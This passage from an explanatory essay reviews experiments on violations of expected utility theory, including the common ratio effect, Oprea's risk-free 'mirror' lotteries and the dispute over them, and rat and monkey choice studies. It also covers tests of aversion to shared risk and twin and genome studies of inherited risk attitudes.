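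Someone who prefers certainty would need a larger prize to give up the certain $1,600, so their answer to that question should be the higher of the two. The errors push the averages in the opposite direction and could hide this preference. The median answer would not have this bias.

Echenique and Tserenjigmid prefer a stricter test based on choices, and they prove that it is unbiased under common models of random choice. When they apply it to existing data, they find that the common ratio effect is still "highly prevalent". Errors like those in the example with 3,000 and 4,000 pounds also cannot explain the 1979 results if everybody has the same preferences. Such errors move choices towards an even split, but they cannot make most people switch sides, as most did in 1979.

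People seem to violate the independence axiom, but not in one simple way. In *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) varied the prizes and probabilities widely and found regularities that no leading alternative to expected utility theory can explain.

Why people dislike option B is also unclear. The usual explanation is that they value certainty, which only A offers. Experiments by Stecher and two colleagues (2020) suggest instead that people are averse to getting nothing, which is possible with B but not with A. A very low utility for getting nothing would not explain the choices, because the inequalities contradict each other whatever u(0) is. This aversion must be to the mere possibility of getting nothing, beyond what its probability warrants.

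An evolutionary theorist might link this aversion to shared risk, under which a type dies out if one generation leaves no offspring, although people who win nothing in a laboratory keep everything they already had. These experiments test only whether people obey the axioms, since none of them compares relatives or measures reproduction.

### Gambles with the risk removed

People also tend to overvalue small chances and undervalue large ones. They may value a 10 per cent chance of $25 at more than its average of $2.50, and a 90 per cent chance at less than $22.50. Similarly, they tend to pay more than the average loss to avoid a small chance of losing $25, and less than the average loss to avoid a large one. Psychologists call this the fourfold pattern and usually attribute it to probability weighting.

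Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, tested whether the way people value lotteries has anything to do with risk. Participants saw descriptions of 100 boxes, for instance 90 that contained $25 and 10 that contained nothing. In the lottery version, they received the contents of one box opened at random. In the "mirror" version, they received the average of all 100 boxes, which in this example is $22.50. Since the mirror involves no risk, attitudes to risk cannot justify valuing it at anything but $22.50.

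In the main experiment, 184 online participants valued 12 lotteries and the 12 matching mirrors by choosing between each one and a list of simple alternatives. By Oprea's measure, the fourfold pattern was 97 per cent as strong in the mirrors as in the lotteries.

Loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains, was 80 per cent as strong with mirrors as with lotteries. In these tasks, half the boxes held a loss and the other half held a gain. If the loss is $10 and the gain is $14, the mirror pays the average, $2, for certain, so a participant who refuses it gives up $2. Many participants still demanded larger gains before they would accept a mirror.

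Participants who deviated most from the average value in lotteries also tended to deviate most in mirrors, with a correlation of 0.68. Eighty-two per cent showed the usual anomalies in the mirrors, and only 14 per cent showed them in the lotteries alone. Three quarters of participants later reported using the same or mostly similar strategies for both.

Making the arithmetic easier, with four boxes instead of 100, had little effect. But the fourfold pattern was much smaller in both lotteries and mirrors among 113 students who had more training and could earn five times as much. Mirrors also resembled lotteries less in this group. The fourfold pattern was 82 per cent as strong in mirrors as in lotteries, and loss aversion was 54 per cent as strong. Oprea also found that replacing the list of alternatives with another standard method of asking for valuations changed them about four times as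 much as removing the risk did.

### The dispute over the mirrors

Some participants may have mistaken the mirrors for lotteries. Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity Comment*, point out that 75 per cent of participants made at least one mistake on the comprehension questions. These participants gave many answers that no sensible attitude to risk could explain, such as valuing a smaller chance of $25 above a larger one. Such answers were five to ten times as common as in earlier studies. Among the quarter who made no mistakes, the median valuation of the mirrors was at or close to the correct amount, while the median valuation of the lotteries still showed the usual anomalies.

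In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea answers that this result depends on using the median. Among the same careful participants, the mean valuation of the mirrors still departs from the correct amount in the usual direction in every task, and about 75 per cent of individual deviations go that way. Oprea adds that the questions were meant to teach the rules and that mistakes became much rarer as participants worked through them. Among those who made no mistakes, deviations in lotteries and in mirrors also remained strongly correlated across participants.

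Both sides' figures could be correct, because a minority of careless participants can produce both. Suppose four fifths of participants value every mirror correctly and one fifth pick a number at random between $0 and $25. The median answers are then correct, but the mean is $4.50 for the mirror worth $2.50 and $20.50 for the mirror worth $22.50, which looks like probability weighting. Most of the individual errors also go in the direction that fits probability weighting, since there is more room above $2.50 than below it, and the reverse for $22.50. If the same people are careless with lotteries, deviations on mirrors and lotteries will also be correlated.

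This example suggests one answer to the research blog Data Colada, which complained that Oprea's 2024 paper does not explain how complexity would produce the same pattern as risk. It also shows why we cannot tell from the correlation whether people use a shared rule of thumb or merely pay little attention. The two sets of valuations are close, but Oprea claims in reply only that the anomalies are *to some degree* a response to the difficulty of valuing lotteries, and says that lotteries and mirrors need not be equivalent.

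Researchers also dispute how to identify mistakes. *Note on When are Decisions Improvable* discusses experiments by Bernheim and colleagues (2026) on caution about small stakes and on the common ratio effect. They tested whether people's uncertainty about their own decisions is a reliable sign that those decisions could be better. The note includes a question to check whether participants confuse confidence in their decision with their chance of winning the money. Oprea's critics have a similar worry, that participants confused mirrors with lotteries.

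Price and Jones suggest that selection favoured distorted weights because they protected lineages from bad years. That would not explain why the same distortion appears in mirrors, where everybody knows exactly what they will get. The part of the distortion that also appears in mirrors is better explained by how people add up complicated quantities. That could still have an evolutionary explanation, such as selection for efficient but noisy perception, but it would not be an evolved preference about risk. The careful participants' results leave room for such a preference, because their typical valuations were distorted for lotteries and not for mirrors.

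### Rats and monkeys

Experiments on animals don't depend on the subjects understanding instructions, but the animals have to learn the odds from experience. In experiments that John Kagel, Raymond Battalio and Leonard Green describe in *Economic Choice Theory* (1995), rats pressed levers that delivered different amounts of food or drink with different probabilities. When the experimenters reduced both probabilities by the same factor, the rats chose the larger reward more often, as people do in the common ratio effect.

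The rats' choices are evidence against the claim that evolved animals always satisfy the independence axiom. However, reducing both chances of food also reduces how much the rats eat, so the comparison is fair only if they are equally hungry in both tests. This problem does not arise when people choose between imaginary sums of money.

Stauffer, Lak and Schultz's dopamine experiment provides evidence on the other side, because utility functions predicted its two monkeys' choices well. But those functions came from gambles with two equally likely amounts of juice, so they measure how the monkeys valued different amounts but not how they treated rare events.

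In 2022, Simone Ferrari-Toniolo, Leo Chi U Seak and Schultz tested the independence axiom directly with three monkeys and thousands of choices. The monkeys reversed their preference in only 8 per cent of the tests. In 46 per cent, the preference became stronger or weaker without reversing, as when an animal goes from choosing an option 80 per cent of the time to 60 per cent. Random errors could produce some such changes, but the researchers found that a model with probability weighting described the choices better than expected utility did.

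Rats, monkeys and people may have inherited their shared departures from expected utility from a common ancestor, or they may have acquired them separately by learning in similar ways. An animal that tries an option 20 times has a 12 per cent chance of never seeing an outcome that occurs one time in ten, so learning alone can distort how it treats rare events. To show inheritance, experimenters would have to compare related and unrelated animals with the same experience.

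### Stacking boxes under a laser

Few experiments test a prediction from evolutionary theory. Oprea and Nikolaus Robalino did so in their 2024 working paper *Are Humans More Averse to Aggregate Risk?* They asked whether people are more cautious when others share their luck, as theory predicts if selection acted on shared risks between separate generations.

Robson and Robalino describe the task. A participant stacks up to 50 boxes, and then a laser fires at a random height. If the laser misses the stack, the participant earns a fixed sum for every box. If it hits, the participant earns nothing. A stack of 25 boxes has the highest average earnings, and a cautious person builds a lower one. Every participant did the task alone and also in one of three social versions:

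| Condition | Who faces the laser | What the participant decides | Prediction if people dislike shared luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID | The participant alone | Their own stack | Baseline |
| LEAD | The participant and 30 others | One height for all 31 stacks | Fewer boxes than alone |
| POS | The participant and 30 others | Their own stack, after seeing the others' | Fewer boxes than alone |
| NEG | The participant and 30 others, but the participant's stack hangs from the ceiling | Their own stack, after seeing the others' | More boxes than alone |

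In POS, a shot tends to hit everybody if it is low and miss everybody if it is high. In NEG, a high shot hits the participant's hanging stack but passes over low stacks on the floor, so the participant tends to lose when the others win. The participant's chances with a given number of boxes are the same in all four conditions, so someone who maximises the expected utility of their own earnings should build the same stack in each.

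When alone, participants stacked 19.5 boxes on average. A stack of that size earns only about 5 per cent less on average than the highest-earning size, and it lowers the chance of a hit from about 50 to 39 per cent. Participants were more cautious in LEAD and POS than when alone, both by a statistically significant amount. In NEG they took slightly more risk than when alone, as the theory predicts, but not significantly so.

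People in POS risked only their own money, so concern about risking other people's money, which might explain the caution in LEAD, cannot explain the caution in POS. People in NEG also saw other people's stacks but did not become more cautious, which counts against copying as the explanation for POS. However, copying could have lowered the stacks in NEG while a dislike of shared luck raised them, so that the two effects cancelled out. The cleanest comparison is therefore between POS and NEG, because participants saw others' stacks in both.

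A dislike of falling behind other people would not easily explain the results. When everybody faces the same laser, a hit usually means the others lose their boxes too, so someone who fears ending up worse off than them should find a shared laser *less* threatening.

The effect appears to be very small. Robson and Robalino summarise caution with the utility function xʳ, where r is 1 for someone indifferent to risk and lower for someone more cautious. The value of r was 0.738 when participants were alone and fell by 0.0118 in LEAD. For someone who stacks 19.5 boxes, this fall amounts to about a fifth of a box. They nevertheless compare the effect to the difference in caution between men and women.

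The models of shared risk predict a much larger gap, at least for offspring. In Robson and Samuelson's example with a 15-year wait before breeding, the coefficient of caution was 0.66 higher for shared risk than for independent risk. The gap in the laboratory was less than a fiftieth as large.

But laboratory experiments test those models only weakly, because in a large population, tying a person's luck to that of 30 others makes almost no difference to selection. Robson and Robalino suggest that people may have evolved a general rule of avoiding shared luck, even in small groups. Finding no aversion to shared luck would therefore not have refuted the models, and finding one supports them only if we also assume that people evolved this rule.

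The experiment is evidence against the claim that people maximise the expected utility of their *own* earnings. They may still maximise the expected utility of everybody's earnings, since a utility function that includes other people's money could fit the results. The experiment also somewhat supports the claim that selection shaped attitudes to risk, because few other theories would have predicted the result, but it provides no evidence that the attitude is inherited.

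### Learning caution from others

People also adjust their attitudes to risk when they find out what others do. Chmura, Nguyen and Biermann (2026), in *Evolutionarily optimal risk aversion*, measured how much risk participants would accept and then told them about others' risky choices. They used a model with an evolutionary parameter for risk aversion to predict how far participants would adjust. The model distinguishes people who hardly adjust because they are confident in their own judgement from people who overreact because they trust others so much.

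Chmura and colleagues have practical uses in mind, such as workers who judge a danger by watching experienced co-workers. Their experiment also matters for claims about inheritance, because if people copy one another's caution, families and whole communities can share an attitude to risk without sharing genes for it. A readiness to copy could itself be inherited, and selection could favour it when other people know more about local dangers. But calling a parameter evolutionary does not show that selection set its value, and moving towards other people's choices does not by itself violate the axioms of expected utility.

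### Twins and genomes

Natural selection can act on attitudes to risk only if people inherit differences in them, and twin studies estimate how much of the variation is genetic. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If attitudes to risk have a correlation of 0.2 between identical twins and 0.1 between fraternal twins, the difference of 0.1 reflects half of the genetic contribution, so doubling it gives a heritability of 20 per cent. This method assumes that identical twins are not raised more alike than fraternal twins in ways that affect their attitudes to risk.

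David Cesarini and colleagues applied the method to Swedish twins in 2009, using experimental choices about risk, and estimated that genetic differences explain about 20 per cent of the variation. That is enough for selection to change people's attitudes to risk. Suppose that in every generation the people who have children are, on average, a tenth of a standard deviation more cautious than their generation as a whole. With a heritability of 20 per cent, their children will be on average a fiftieth of a standard deviation more cautious than the previous generation. If nothing else changes, 50 generations of this would raise average caution by one standard deviation.

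In 2019, Richard Karlsson Linnér and colleagues looked for genes associated with risk-taking, using data from more than a million people who had reported how willing they were to take risks. They found 99 regions of the genome associated with the answers. Each had a tiny effect, and a score that combined variants across the genome explained at most about 1.6 per cent of the differences between people. Genes that earlier researchers had suspected, including some related to dopamine, were not more strongly associated with the answers than other genes.

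These studies support the claim that people inherit differences in caution, but not that they inherit departures from the axioms, since cautious and bold people can both maximise expected utility. To test whether the departures are heritable, researchers would have to have twins make pairs of choices like those of Allais, and repeat them often enough to separate preferences from random errors.

Heritable variation also does not show that selection favoured any particular attitude to risk. Strong, steady selection tends to remove such variation, and a trait can vary genetically without ever having affected reproduction. A heritability of 20 per cent fits poorly with Heller and Nehama's model, in which chance determines who is bold. The conflict is limited, however, because the model concerns shared risks and the twins chose between private ones.

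Robson and Robalino cite a survey of 80,000 people in 76 countries, and later work by Anke Becker, Benjamin Enke and Armin Falk, who found that populations differ more in their economic attitudes if their ancestors separated earlier. We would expect this if attitudes to risk had evolved differently in different places. But populations that separated earlier have also had longer to develop different customs, and their genes can drift apart by chance, so we would see much the same pattern even if selection had played no part.
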